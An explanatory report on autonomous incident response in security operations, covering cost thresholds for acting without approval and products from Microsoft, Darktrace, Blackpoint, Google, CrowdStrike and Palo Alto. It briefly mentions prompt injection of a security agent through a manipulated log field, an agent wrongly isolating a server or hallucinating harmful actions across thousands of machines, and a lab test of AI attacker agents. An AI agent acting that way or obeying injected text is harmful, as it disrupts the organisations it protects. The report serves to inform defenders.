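# Autonomous Incident Response by AI Agents: Where It Is Deployed and Why Most Organisations Require Human Approval

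## What incident response involves and what full autonomy would mean

Incident response is the work of noticing an attack on an organisation's computer systems, finding out what happened, stopping the attack, removing the attacker and getting people back to work. A security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches for attacks, does most of this work. Software has long helped these teams, and vendors now sell AI systems that can do parts of the job unaided.

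Response is autonomous when software acts on live systems without a person approving the action. The action can be as small as cutting one laptop off the network. End-to-end autonomy means that software handles detection, investigation, containment, remediation and recovery with no human decision. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) write in *SecODD*, a proposal for governing automated cyber defence, that fully unattended defence is not yet ordinary practice. A common, stronger claim is that most enterprise policies prohibit autonomous response. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary, which an ordinary break-in can illustrate.

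### One phished employee

Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email with an attachment and a link to what looks like the company's sign-in page. The clerk enters their password on the page, then opens the attachment, which installs malware on their laptop. The attacker now has access to both the laptop and the clerk's account.

Detection comes first. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on laptops and servers and can isolate a machine, detects the attachment launching a script. The identity system, which checks passwords and grants access, logs a sign-in from a country the clerk has never visited. Both records go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a database that automatically checks them against rules people have written and raises an alert. Most alerts come to nothing. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security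 Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which security operations centre (SOC) teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, and other work in which up to 99% of alerts were false.

An analyst has to investigate the alert. In Microsoft's phishing playbook for customers, the analyst finds the message's identifier, traces everyone who received it, and checks who clicked or typed in a password. The analyst then searches the sign-in logs, EDR records and mailbox for unfamiliar logins, stolen access tokens or permissions granted to outside applications. Tools fetch this data, but the analyst judges whether the alert is a real incident.

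Containment means stopping the attack from spreading. The EDR tool isolates the laptop, and the identity system disables the account and ends its open sessions. These commands take seconds, but deciding to issue them can take much longer. In the account playbook of SenseOn, a security vendor, the analyst first counts the affected users and escalates internally if there are more than two. Any account on the customer's priority list goes to a senior analyst, and the analyst disables an account only after getting approval. The authority to shut down or rebuild critical services may rest with an organisation's leadership, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

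It is easy to leave containment incomplete. Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, warns that a password reset will not remove an attacker who has stolen a session token, the digital pass that keeps a user signed in. Revoking the longer-lived "refresh" token does not end access at once either. If a company copies accounts from its own directory to the cloud, the copying can re-enable a disabled account.

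Remediation removes the attacker's foothold. *Mitigating the impact of incidents in M365*, advice from New Zealand's cyber-emergency team, CERT NZ, shows why this is a separate job. In its example, the attacker sets up a rule that forwards the victim's incoming mail. Resetting the password stops the attacker from sending mail from the account, but the rule keeps forwarding incoming mail, so the attacker can still read it. In the clerk's case, administrators would have to find and delete any such rule, remove the phishing email from every mailbox, and clean or rebuild the laptop.

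In recovery, the clerk goes back to work with a restored machine, a new password and a second sign-in check, once somebody has decided that it is safe. IT staff do most of the recovery work, and the owners of the affected systems advise on what to restore first.

Under full autonomy, software alone would decide whether the alert is real, what to cut off, what to delete and when to let the clerk back in. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* reports that practitioners get real value from AI that enriches alerts and filters out noise, but that very few organisations have earned a meaningful return on autonomous decisions and response. Kaspersky sells security software and gives no figures for this finding, so it is best read as an informed impression.

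### Scripts, classifiers and agents

People call three different kinds of software autonomous. The simplest is a fixed script, or playbook, which runs steps written in advance. If the EDR tool detects known malware, for example, the script isolates the machine, opens a ticket and notifies the owner. Anyone can read the script to see beforehand what it will do, but it works poorly against attacks its author did not foresee.

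A trained classifier uses past examples to estimate how likely it is that a pattern of activity is an attack. Above a set score, it triggers the only action it can take, which people chose in advance, as Microsoft's attack disruption feature does. Nobody can predict exactly which cases it will flag, but its owner can measure its precision (the share of flagged cases that are attacks) and its recall (the share of attacks it catches).

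An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry them out. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes one that runs on a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters. It reads logs and alerts and tracks six yes-or-no questions: whether the attack is contained, its scope known, the evidence preserved, the attacker removed, the system hardened and the service restored. At each turn it proposes several actions, simulates the recovery after each, and picks the one with the shortest expected recovery time. If the next alerts differ from those it predicted, it revises its guess about the attacker's tactics and makes a new plan. Gao and colleagues tested it on recorded incident logs, not on a live network where its actions could do damage.

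*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes traditional tools, which execute predefined patterns, from agents, which reason about their approach and change it as they go. An agent can choose an action that nobody listed, and it reads text that the attacker may have written. Kaspersky points out that an attacker can use a single manipulated log field to attack the agent, a technique known as prompt injection. One remedy it describes is to let the AI investigate and leave high-impact steps, such as isolating a machine, to fixed code. A product built this way is part agent and part script, so its autonomy has to be judged separately for each action.

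### Four levels of authority

An organisation can give any kind of incident response software one of four levels of authority over an action. The software may only recommend, in which case an analyst reads "isolate this laptop" and does it by hand. It may act after approval, with the command ready to run when a person clicks. It may act unless vetoed, announcing the action and going ahead if nobody objects within, say, five minutes. Or it may act alone, and people find out afterwards. Organisations that let software act alone usually set limits in advance, and an action within those limits is called a pre-authorised action.

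"Act unless vetoed" is the hardest arrangement to classify, because it depends on someone being available to use the veto. Kang and colleagues propose measuring this as the probability that a qualified person could override the software within the time allowed, estimated from acknowledgement logs and on-call records. At three in the morning with nobody on call, that probability is close to zero, and the software is effectively acting alone after a five-minute delay.

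Published scales divide the range of autonomy differently (Mohsin and colleagues use five levels, from manual work to minimal oversight), but on any of them it makes little sense to assign a single level to a whole organisation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) already treated the extent of automation as a separate choice for each function. In a SOC, it is natural to make that choice for each action on each asset. Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a playbook that isolates ordinary machines automatically but waits for an analyst before acting on a critical server or a privileged account.

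Kang and colleagues formalise this by borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which the car may drive itself. For security software, the domain is a set of permitted combinations of asset, time window, data sensitivity and action. In their worked example, the software may isolate non-production machines but needs two human approvals to act on customer-facing services. When information about planned system changes is missing or out of date, it may only recommend actions. It may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation.

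The clerk's company could use all four levels at once. Its software might isolate the laptop without approval, disable the clerk's account unless someone vetoes it, ask before disabling the finance director's account, and only recommend actions that affect the payroll server. If a survey asked whether the company lets AI act without approval, neither yes nor no would be fully accurate.

### When acting alone pays

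Mohsin and colleagues propose a formula for choosing the level of autonomy, which falls with the complexity and risk of a task and rises with trust in the system. The formula leaves out the harm caused by delay, although avoiding that harm is the main reason to let software act alone.

A rule that includes it takes a few lines. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, given the evidence so far. Let *L* be the loss that immediate action avoids, and *C* the cost of wrongful containment, meaning containment applied to a legitimate user, device or service. If the software acts at once, it makes a costly mistake only when there is no attack, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits for a person, the wait does harm only when the attack is real, so the expected cost of waiting is *pL*. Acting alone pays when

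*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Medicine has had this rule for about half a century. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to find how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply it to security alerts. They assume that a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. Their threshold is for asking an analyst to look further, so a false alarm wastes only the analyst's time, but containment in response to a false alarm can do far more harm.

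*L* is only the damage the attack does between the moment the software could have acted and the moment a person would have, not the attack's total damage. It may be tiny if an analyst answers within two minutes, or nearly the whole total if nobody looks until Monday. *C* also depends on time, since it grows until someone notices the mistake and reverses it.

The figures below are invented. In each case the alert has a 60% chance of being real.

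| Invented case | *L* | *C* | Threshold | At *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's laptop | $20,000 | $500 | 2.4% | Act alone |
| Payroll server, day before payday | $150,000 | $600,000 | 80% | Wait for a person |
| Payroll server, quiet week | $150,000 | $30,000 | 17% | Act alone |

For the laptop, the expected cost is $12,000 if the software waits and $200 if it acts. For the server on the day before payday, the expected cost is $90,000 if the software waits and $240,000 if it acts, so it should wait even though the server is the more valuable target. A week later, the software should act, because a few hours without the server would no longer delay anyone's wages.

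A milder action can also lower the threshold. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) uses an outside party's ratings of each machine type's importance, from 1 to 5, and assumes that restricting a machine's connections is half as disruptive as shutting it down. Halving *C* for the payday server would lower the threshold from 80% to 67% if the milder step stopped the attack equally well.

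Real values are much harder to find. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) takes its inputs from a study of MGM Resorts, the casino company: $15 million to isolate the network, an expected loss of $92.58 million, and a probability of about 0.739 that the attacker can exploit the weakness. Its threshold for automatic isolation is 0.219, which equals 15 divided by 0.739 × 92.58. This calculation counts the cost of isolation whether or not the attack is real. The rule above counts it only when isolation was a mistake, and gives about 0.18 on the same inputs. The published threshold is less precise than its three decimal places suggest, because it depends heavily on exploitability, which a defender can only estimate. Lowering exploitability to 0.45 raises the threshold to 0.360.

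When nobody can put a dollar figure on the outcomes, Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability that action is warranted and working out what cost ratio would justify acting. If that probability is 20%, acting is justified only if the cost of holding back is more than four times the cost of acting wrongly. An analyst can often judge whether it is without knowing either amount.

The rule also needs a well-calibrated *p*. About 60% of the alerts that a system scores at 0.6 should turn out to be attacks, and Chowdhury and Tanvir stress that raw model scores often fail this test and need correcting first. An AI agent's report of "high confidence" cannot serve as *p* until someone has compared such verdicts with what really happened. The missing evidence may also be outside the security tools. In one scenario from Kang and colleagues, software detects files being renamed in bulk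 on an important server, mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware and isolates the machine. A person could intervene and the rollback works, but the software's limits do not account for the migration window.

The comparison so far assumes that the approver never makes mistakes, which favours human approval. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare person and machine using the misses and false alarms of both. Suppose the approver wrongly agrees to contain a share *a* of harmless cases. Waiting for approval then prevents only part of the cost of wrongful containment, and acting alone is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*C*. If the approver agrees to everything, *a* is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so waiting adds delay without preventing any wrongful containment.

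However, the rule treats each case separately, and software can repeat one mistake everywhere. Kaspersky warns that a hallucination could set off harmful actions on hundreds or thousands of machines at once. Losing one laptop for a morning might cost $500, but losing 5,000 in the same morning would cost far more than 5,000 times as much and could close the company. That is a good reason to cap how many machines the software may isolate in an hour, even if each isolation passes the test.

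### Prohibited, subject to approval, or left out

Once an organisation has decided what it wants, it still has to write it down. According to Nelson and colleagues, most incident response policies set out roles and authorities, such as who may disconnect or shut down equipment. Such a policy can treat autonomous action in three ways, which people often confuse.

An organisation can prohibit autonomous response, so that no software may contain or remediate anything without a human decision. Taken literally, this rule would stop antivirus software from quarantining a malicious file by itself, which is one of the automatic steps that the NIST guide suggests organisations consider.

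An organisation can require approval for particular actions. For example, the duty manager might have to agree before any person or software isolates a production server. For that server, this has the same effect as a ban on autonomous action, but the software may still investigate, prepare the command and run it once the manager agrees. The rule doesn't restrict other actions, and the organisation can loosen it one action at a time. A single policy can also combine approval requirements with outright bans, as the worked example from Kang and colleagues does with its dual approvals and short list of forbidden actions.

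A policy can also fail to address autonomous action. If it was written with human responders in mind, it may list who can disconnect a server without mentioning software, which neither bans nor authorises autonomous action. Whoever configures the security product then decides, and may keep the vendor's default settings. A company where an analyst approves every isolation may have a ban, an approval rule or no rule at all, and an outsider would have to read its policy to find out which.

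## Automatic containment already built into security products

Several widely used security products act on live systems without anyone's approval, so the vendor's default settings matter. Antivirus software has done this for decades. It blocks files it recognises as malicious and moves them to quarantine, a locked folder from which an administrator can restore them. Microsoft (2017) described how the antivirus program in Windows blocked most new malware the first time it encountered it, usually with methods that ran on the computer itself and more rarely with help from Microsoft's cloud service. Spam filters also work unattended. Services that protect websites from denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic, do the same because nobody could review millions of requests one at a time.

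Unattended blocking causes little controversy because a mistake usually means only that someone has to ask for a file back or reload a web page. Wrongly cutting off a whole computer or suspending an account does more harm, so a vendor that automates those actions needs stronger evidence.

### How Microsoft's software reaches a verdict

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products that covers devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications. Its automatic attack disruption feature contains attacks while they are in progress. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* (2023), the feature at first handled only business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hijacked mailbox to trick people into sending money, and ransomware that an attacker spreads by hand. *Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption* (Partyka, 2024) cites about 21,000 complaints of business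 email compromise and 2,300 of ransomware to the FBI in 2022.

Microsoft initially kept the feature away from customers' key systems. Raviv Tamir, then the vice president in charge of the product, told TechRepublic that everyone would applaud if the software stopped ransomware, but that isolating machines over a false alarm would seriously disrupt the business.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the feature works in three stages. It first combines signals from different products into a single incident. In the example of the phished clerk, a script launching from an attachment, a sign-in from a new country and a new mail-forwarding rule might each have an innocent explanation, but together they look like an attack. The software then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and finally contains them. Combining signals before acting distinguishes the feature from antivirus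 software, which can block a file based on a single indicator.

Security products with automatic containment use several kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The models choose from a fixed list of actions, so the software is still not an AI agent.

Microsoft defines high confidence by the precision of its detectors, the models and rules that each recognise a pattern of attack. For containment actions, it requires at least 99% precision, measured on real customer data. A new detector first runs in audit mode so that Microsoft can check its verdicts before relying on them. To judge whether they were right, Microsoft combines machine-learning outputs, evidence from its other products and the judgement of its experts. It then gradually releases the detectors that pass, and its staff continue to review the detectors' actions.

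A precision of 99% means that about one verdict in 100 is wrong. Under the cost rule described earlier, acting on a 99% probability is worthwhile whenever wrongful containment would cost less than 99 times the loss from waiting, which is true for almost any office laptop. A vendor has good reason to require such high precision because it doesn't know what each customer's machines are worth.

The precision figure is an average, so the evidence in a particular case may be weaker. Microsoft's overview gives no figure for recall, and a detector could reach 99% precision by flagging only the most blatant attacks and missing the rest. Microsoft also grades its own detectors, partly with machine-learning outputs, so the grading could miss errors it shares with the detector.

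### Four ways to contain an attack

Microsoft lists four main containment actions. Each leaves the attacker some room.

| Action | What the software does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Makes other Defender-protected devices refuse contact with the suspect device | The suspect device can still reach systems that Defender does not protect |
| Isolate device | Cuts the device off from the network, except for security services | The attacker can use a stolen account from another machine |
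| Contain user | Blocks the account's activity on Defender-protected devices | The account stays enabled in the company's directory |
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the directory | Malware already on a device can keep running |

Isolation takes effect on the compromised machine itself, so that machine must have Defender software. Containment makes every other machine block the suspect one, which is why Tamir called it "reverse isolation". It therefore works even against devices without Defender, such as a personal laptop or a forgotten printer.

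The contain user and disable user actions differ in a similar way. If Defender only contained the clerk's account, an attacker with the password could presumably still read the clerk's cloud mailbox. Disabling the account would block that access but also lock out the clerk. When Microsoft introduced user containment, staff couldn't trigger it by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender can automatically contain compromised user accounts*.

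*Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on Microsoft's own blog, says automatic containment now extends to critical servers such as domain controllers, which check sign-ins across a Windows network. The software blocks only the network functions that the attacker is abusing, so a mistake should cause less disruption than a full shutdown would.

Automatic device isolation is newer, and Microsoft listed it as a preview feature in May 2026. The company had found that more serious attacks were starting on the device, where malicious code keeps running whatever happens to the user's account. For now, the feature covers workstations but not servers.

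These actions do not necessarily end an attack. Microsoft describes a 2023 case in which attackers tried to encrypt a company's devices over the network from a hijacked account, about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had already contained the account, so the devices that Defender protected were safe. The attackers came back later that day with other accounts.

In a case reported by Microsoft (2026), Defender had blocked or disabled some accounts by the fifth day of the attack, but the attacker still held other privileged ones. The attacker used them to turn off Defender's protections and then distribute ransomware, both through Group Policy, the Windows system for sending settings to many machines at once. Defender responded by containing more than a dozen compromised accounts and devices in a second round. The first round had worked as designed, but nobody had yet removed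 the attacker.

### When "require approval" does not cover containment

Defender lets an administrator set an automation level for each group of devices, and Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five. At the "Full" level, the software deals with threats automatically. The three "Semi" levels require approval either for changes to core system folders, for changes outside temporary and download folders, or for all changes. At the fifth, it takes no automated action.

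According to Microsoft's configuration guide, Defender's Semi setting allows attack disruption to run without manual approval, although an administrator who chose "require approval for all folders" might reasonably expect otherwise. A person has to approve the removal of a suspicious file, but Defender can cut the whole machine off the network automatically. To exempt a group of devices from containment, the administrator has to choose "No automated response", which also stops automatic investigation of those devices.

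An organisation's account of its own rules is therefore less reliable. A security manager could sincerely say that the company requires approval for every remediation, even though Defender can contain its laptops and accounts without human oversight.

Customers can also exempt individual accounts and network addresses. Microsoft advises against it, because an attacker can use an exempt account or machine without triggering containment. However, a SANS Institute paper, reported in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), warns that in certain conditions an attacker could use the automatic response to disable every user account. An exempt emergency administrator account might then be the only way to regain access.

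Staff can reverse any automatic action from Defender's web portal, but Microsoft tells them to finish investigating first, since an early release could let the attacker continue the attack. A company's own software can also undo containment by accident. Some companies run a script that regularly checks whether every current employee has a working account, and Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account Defender has just disabled.

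### On by default, for an unknown number of organisations

Attack disruption is on by default for customers who have a suitable licence and the relevant Defender products. Microsoft says users of its small-business version don't have to turn it on, and the security blogger Appel describes the same default in the version for larger organisations. The feature originally drew on several products at once, but Microsoft later extended it to customers who have only the product for laptops and servers. These customers only need to connect their devices.

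Turning the whole feature off takes more effort, because the customer has to open a support case and briefly explain why. Microsoft then keeps sending the alerts but takes no automatic action. An organisation can therefore have autonomous containment without having decided to allow it.

Microsoft's published figures show heavy use, but they count attacks and devices rather than customers. In November 2026, a post on Microsoft's *defender news* page said that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month, protects 580,000 devices from encryption and stops ransomware in an average of 30 seconds. A year earlier, Microsoft said that the feature had disabled nearly half a million accounts "in recent months". During the first private trial, the feature stopped 38 email-fraud attacks at 27 organisations, according to Microsoft's announcement, but that figure is far too old and too small to show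 how widely the feature is used today.

Microsoft says that Defender's precision is at least 99%. At 68,000 disruptions a month, that would mean at most about 680 mistaken containments a month across all customers, though any one customer would rarely see one.

In November 2026, Microsoft introduced a preview of vulnerability shielding, which temporarily restricts access to a machine with a known flaw until someone installs the patch. Before any attack, an AI agent proposes the restrictions, tests them against 90 days of the customer's past activity and waits for approval. During an attack, Defender applies shielding to exposed machines by itself. The action is similar in both cases, but delay does much more harm once an attacker is inside.

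### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft illustrates device isolation with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user opened a malicious file, which launched mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse. The program contacted the attacker's server and fetched more malicious code. Microsoft gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | The user opens the file and mshta.exe fetches the second stage of the attack |
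| 09:23:20 | The second stage runs, and two detection systems raise alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the device |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation command starts |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete |

Defender isolated the machine 128 seconds after detecting the attack, with no human involved. It spent most of that time, 102 seconds, deciding what to do, then 14 seconds starting the command and 12 carrying it out. The decision involved linking the alerts, checking for signs that the attack had spread to other machines (there were none) and choosing isolation as the action most likely to stop it. Microsoft says that it saw no further malicious activity, and that the analyst who picked up the case found the machine already contained.

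The 128 seconds exclude the time before detection. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker's code may have been on the machine for between 80 seconds and 53 minutes before the first alert. A separate table in the same post contradicts this, listing the time the file was opened as about 09:23:20.

In Microsoft's timeline, the second stage of the attack arrived and ran, and the attacker had begun preparing a way to stay on the machine. Isolation came before the code could fetch anything more or spread. Some retellings overstate how early the attack was stopped. CyberExperts (2026), for example, wrote that the second stage never arrived.

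The feature worked on a real company's network in this case, and QNET's parent group praises it in the same post. But Microsoft, which sells the product, chose the case and wrote the account. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and establish lasting access to the network, which is plausible. It doesn't say how long QNET's analysts would have taken to respond, so readers can't tell how much damage the software prevented.

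### Darktrace and the move away from confirmation

Darktrace, another security company, sells a product that learns how each customer's network normally behaves and responds to deviations. It can block traffic on particular ports, restrict a device to its usual "pattern of life" or, in the most severe response, quarantine the device. The milder actions let an employee keep doing ordinary work.

Customers can choose between human confirmation m, in which an operator must approve each action, and autonomous mode. Other vendors offer a similar choice. In Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, a single checkbox controls whether the system isolates a machine automatically or waits for an administrator.

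AAA Washington, a motoring club that also sells insurance and travel, had security tools but no round-the-clock staff, and its security team was not confident of containing an attack at three in the morning (Nichols, 2022, *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response*). The club considered hiring an outside security operations centre, but worried that analysts serving hundreds of customers would not understand its business. It tried Darktrace instead, starting with human confirmation.

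The club described itself as risk-averse and at first required an operator to approve every action. The software took about two weeks to learn the network. Nichols, a security analyst at the club, writes that the software's proposed actions soon proved extremely accurate and caused little disruption, and that it never did anything as drastic as quarantining a device. The article implies that the club then let the software act alone, but gives no date for the change.

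Confirmation mode was useful as a trial because the team could compare each proposal with what it would have done itself. But the club had bought the product because nobody was available to respond overnight, and confirmation mode still needed someone to approve each action.

The article appeared on Darktrace's blog and gives no error rate. It describes only one satisfied customer, so it can't show how many others switched to autonomous mode or how many later switched back.

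Darktrace has since tested both modes in its own laboratory. Its paper *Offensive Agents* (2026) describes 42 runs in which researchers gave AI attackers a foothold in an isolated Windows network and told them to retrieve a file that only a top-level administrator could read. The level of protection on the network varied between runs. The attackers ran on GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for offensive security testing. Some runs used a simple set-up called Pi, and others used ARTEX, a framework in which several agents work together.

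No attacker reached the file when Darktrace ran in autonomous mode. Against the Pi agents, it took a median of 1 minute 46 seconds from detection to the first block and 3 minutes 32 seconds to full containment. In confirmation mode, the Pi agents got the file in most runs. The successful runs took a median of about 33 minutes, and the fastest took just over ten minutes.

The researchers deliberately approved none of the proposed actions because they wanted to know how long the attackers would need if nobody interfered. The test therefore compared automatic response with no response at all, which makes it weaker evidence against human approval than it first appears. Darktrace concludes that a person would have only seconds to review an alert and approve a response, but its own timings suggest minutes. The first alert usually came within a few minutes, and even the fastest attacker needed ten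 minutes to finish. An analyst might well have approved a block in time if at a desk, but probably not if asleep at home.

The ARTEX results are weaker evidence about Darktrace's response, because those attackers failed to get the file even when nothing blocked them. One cautious attacker also went undetected for nearly 28 minutes. Autonomous mode has no speed advantage over confirmation mode until the software detects something.

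### What people still have to do

Microsoft's and Darktrace's systems are both limited to a short list of containment actions that staff can undo. Both are designed to act only on strong evidence, although only Microsoft publishes a precision figure. These limits make unattended action easier to accept, but undoing an action doesn't repair all the disruption it caused. Staff can reconnect an isolated laptop in seconds, but its owner may already have lost a morning's work or missed the deadline for an urgent payment.

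Neither system is close to handling an incident from start to finish on its own. The software investigates only enough to act. At QNET, Defender isolated the machine, although Microsoft could say only that the malicious file had "likely" come by email or a browser download. Someone still had to find out how the file got in and whether other employees had received it.

Remediation is partly automated. At the "Full" automation level, Defender can remove malicious files without approval. Staff still have to check that nothing else remains and decide whether to rebuild the machine. Microsoft says its customers' security teams keep complete control of investigating, remediating and bringing systems back online.

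One exception is automatic isolation, which has a time limit. When it expires, Defender automatically reconnects the device so that a mistake doesn't keep an employee offline indefinitely. Microsoft's overview doesn't give the length of the limit. If nobody has cleaned the device by then, it could rejoin the network with the malware still on it. A company with no staff at weekends would need to know whether isolation that starts on Friday night lasts until Monday morning.

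## AI agents that investigate and respond: what vendors and their customers run

Microsoft's and Darktrace's products contain attacks by choosing from a short list of actions. Several vendors now also sell AI agents built on large language models, which can investigate an alert in ways that nobody scripted. Most of these agents start investigating on their own but don't contain an attack until the customer allows it. The clearest exception is a product that suspends email and cloud accounts without human approval, though it may not use a language model to decide when to do so.

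Most of the public evidence comes from vendors. Their product documentation is the most reliable part, because customers use it to configure live systems. Vendors often announce features before shipping them, and they use the word "autonomous" very loosely in advertisements.

### Suspending accounts without approval

Blackpoint Cyber provides security monitoring through managed service providers, firms that run IT for other companies. In July 2026 it released its AI SOC Agent, which contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The press release, Blackpoint Cyber (2026), calls it "the first generally available autonomous response capability", which can't be true of the whole market because Microsoft's attack disruption was already containing accounts in 2023. Its launch post, *The Clock Is Ticking*, calls it only Blackpoint's first such capability.

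The product page, *Attackers Move in Seconds Defenses Often Take Hours*, lists what the agent looks for. Its signals include sign-ins from two places too far apart for one traveller, access at odd hours, unusual use of applications and the known habits of attackers. A machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. If the evidence for a particular attack pattern, such as a suspicious login or a suspicious inbox rule, passes a confidence threshold, the agent does three things:

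- suspends the account
- ends its open sessions
- forces a password reset

The agent acts with "no ticket, no approval queue". If the evidence falls below the threshold or the case calls for a different action, the agent sends the case and its reasoning to a Blackpoint analyst.

Blackpoint illustrates the sequence with a made-up example. The agent detects a suspicious login at 12:09:00 and decides four seconds later that the evidence is strong enough to act. It suspends the account at 12:09:11 and has ended the sessions and forced the reset by 12:09:18. It notifies the human analysts at 12:09:21, after completing all of these steps without their approval.

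In the case of the phished clerk, this would shut the attacker out of the clerk's mailbox. Ending the sessions would also stop the attacker from using a stolen session token. But the agent would leave the malware on the clerk's laptop, and deleting a mail-forwarding rule is not one of its three actions. For the cloud account to stay disabled, someone at the customer or its IT provider also has to disable the matching account in the customer's own directory, an instruction given in a sample incident report on the same page.

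Blackpoint Cyber's agent cannot yet isolate a machine by itself. The company's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds* says that autonomous containment for laptops and servers "is being validated".

Blackpoint's analysts set the thresholds and the list of permitted actions. Before letting the agent act alone, the company ran it alongside those analysts until its decisions consistently matched theirs. This is a sensible test, much like Microsoft's audit mode, although an agent trained to match analysts will also learn their mistakes. Blackpoint doesn't publish how often the agent and the analysts agreed. It also gives inconsistent figures for the training data, citing forensic evidence from hundreds of breaches and records from nearly a million accounts in its press release, but thousands of breaches and millions of accounts in its launch post of the same day.

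The published results all concern speed. Blackpoint reports that it contains a compromised account in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best. It also says that "early results" show a 98% cut in the time spent on containment. If both figures measure the same thing, the old average was at most about 100 minutes. Blackpoint reports disrupting one account every 18 minutes during 2025, or about 29,000 over the year. That was before the agent's general release, so the figure covers Blackpoint's whole service and is little evidence of how the agent performs.

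Blackpoint gives no precision or recall figures. It promises "No false positives and alert fatigue" on a sales page titled *Grow Your Business Fighthing [sic] the #1 Threat Vector*, yet its product page says that after a false positive, the customer contacts Blackpoint, an analyst re-enables the account, and the team adjusts the model. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on how soon somebody reports it. A sales manager who signs in from a foreign hotel through an unfamiliar network could look like an attacker, and might lose a morning's work before reaching anyone who can help.

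Blackpoint's product may not be an AI agent by the definitions used here. Blackpoint describes a trained model, confidence thresholds and three fixed actions, and doesn't say that a large language model makes the decision. As described, the product works more like Microsoft's classifiers than like software that plans its own response.

The agent does act alone, though, and Blackpoint includes it in every tier of its identity service at no extra charge. Blackpoint doesn't say in its launch material whether a customer can insist on approving each suspension. But the person who would otherwise have approved it works for Blackpoint, so these customers had already delegated the decision. STF Consulting, the only customer Blackpoint names in the launch, credits the "combination of Blackpoint's AI and security analysts". A second customer, Integritek, praises the SOC for investigating and acting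 but doesn't mention the agent, and neither company gives any results.

### Automatic investigation, with containment off by default

The larger vendors have been more cautious. Google's Triage and Investigation Agent works inside Google Security Operations, which includes a SIEM system. Once a customer opts in, the agent investigates supported alerts automatically by default, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. It waits five minutes for late records to arrive, then searches the logs, checks files and addresses against Google's threat intelligence, and reconstructs which program launched which. It uses what it finds to plan further searches.

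An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The analyst receives a verdict, a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps. None of the agent's listed tools changes anything on a live system. With the standard delay, a typical verdict arrives about six minutes after the alert. Blackpoint's software would usually have suspended the account by then.

Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), who both work for Google Cloud, report in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that the agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and does in a minute what typically takes an analyst half an hour. They don't say how often its verdicts were right.

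CrowdStrike, whose main product is EDR software, sells a set of agents called Charlotte AI. By default, these agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations, according to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*. An authorised member of the customer's security team must configure and approve any action that would affect the customer's systems.

CrowdStrike advertises that Charlotte triages alerts with more than 98% accuracy, meaning that its verdicts match those of CrowdStrike's own expert analysts. This is a much weaker claim than Microsoft's 99% precision. If 2 alerts in 100 were real attacks, software that called every alert harmless would be 98% accurate and would never catch an attacker. A customer would need to know Charlotte's precision to judge whether its verdicts are good enough to trigger containment, and CrowdStrike's page doesn't give that figure.

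Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XSIAM platform has a feature called Agentic Response, which lets an automation rule start an agent when a certain kind of alert appears. The agent works without supervision until it needs to take an action marked as sensitive. It then stops and creates a task for a person to approve or decline the action, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)*. The feature is in preview, and customers have to ask the company to turn it on.

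The description of one suggested use, "containment & L1 remediation", covers only "automatically pulling in relevant data points", although the label sounds like action on live systems. In another, more concrete use, the agent works out why a cloud service is misconfigured and then picks which pre-approved playbook to run.

*Architecting Autonomous SecOps*, a Palo Alto community post, describes how AgentiX, the company's framework for building agents, requires a person to approve actions such as isolating a machine or deleting a firewall rule. The company's "Autonomous Playbooks", ready-made automations that customers can use without modification, also need an analyst's approval before any "sensitive or impactful" action, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Unveiling Autonomous Playbooks*.

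Other vendors present human approval as a selling point. Elastic, which sells a security platform built around its search software, says in *What is an agentic security operations platform?* that such a platform "is not a fully autonomous SOC". Its agents investigate and write the response plan, and a person approves every action before it runs.

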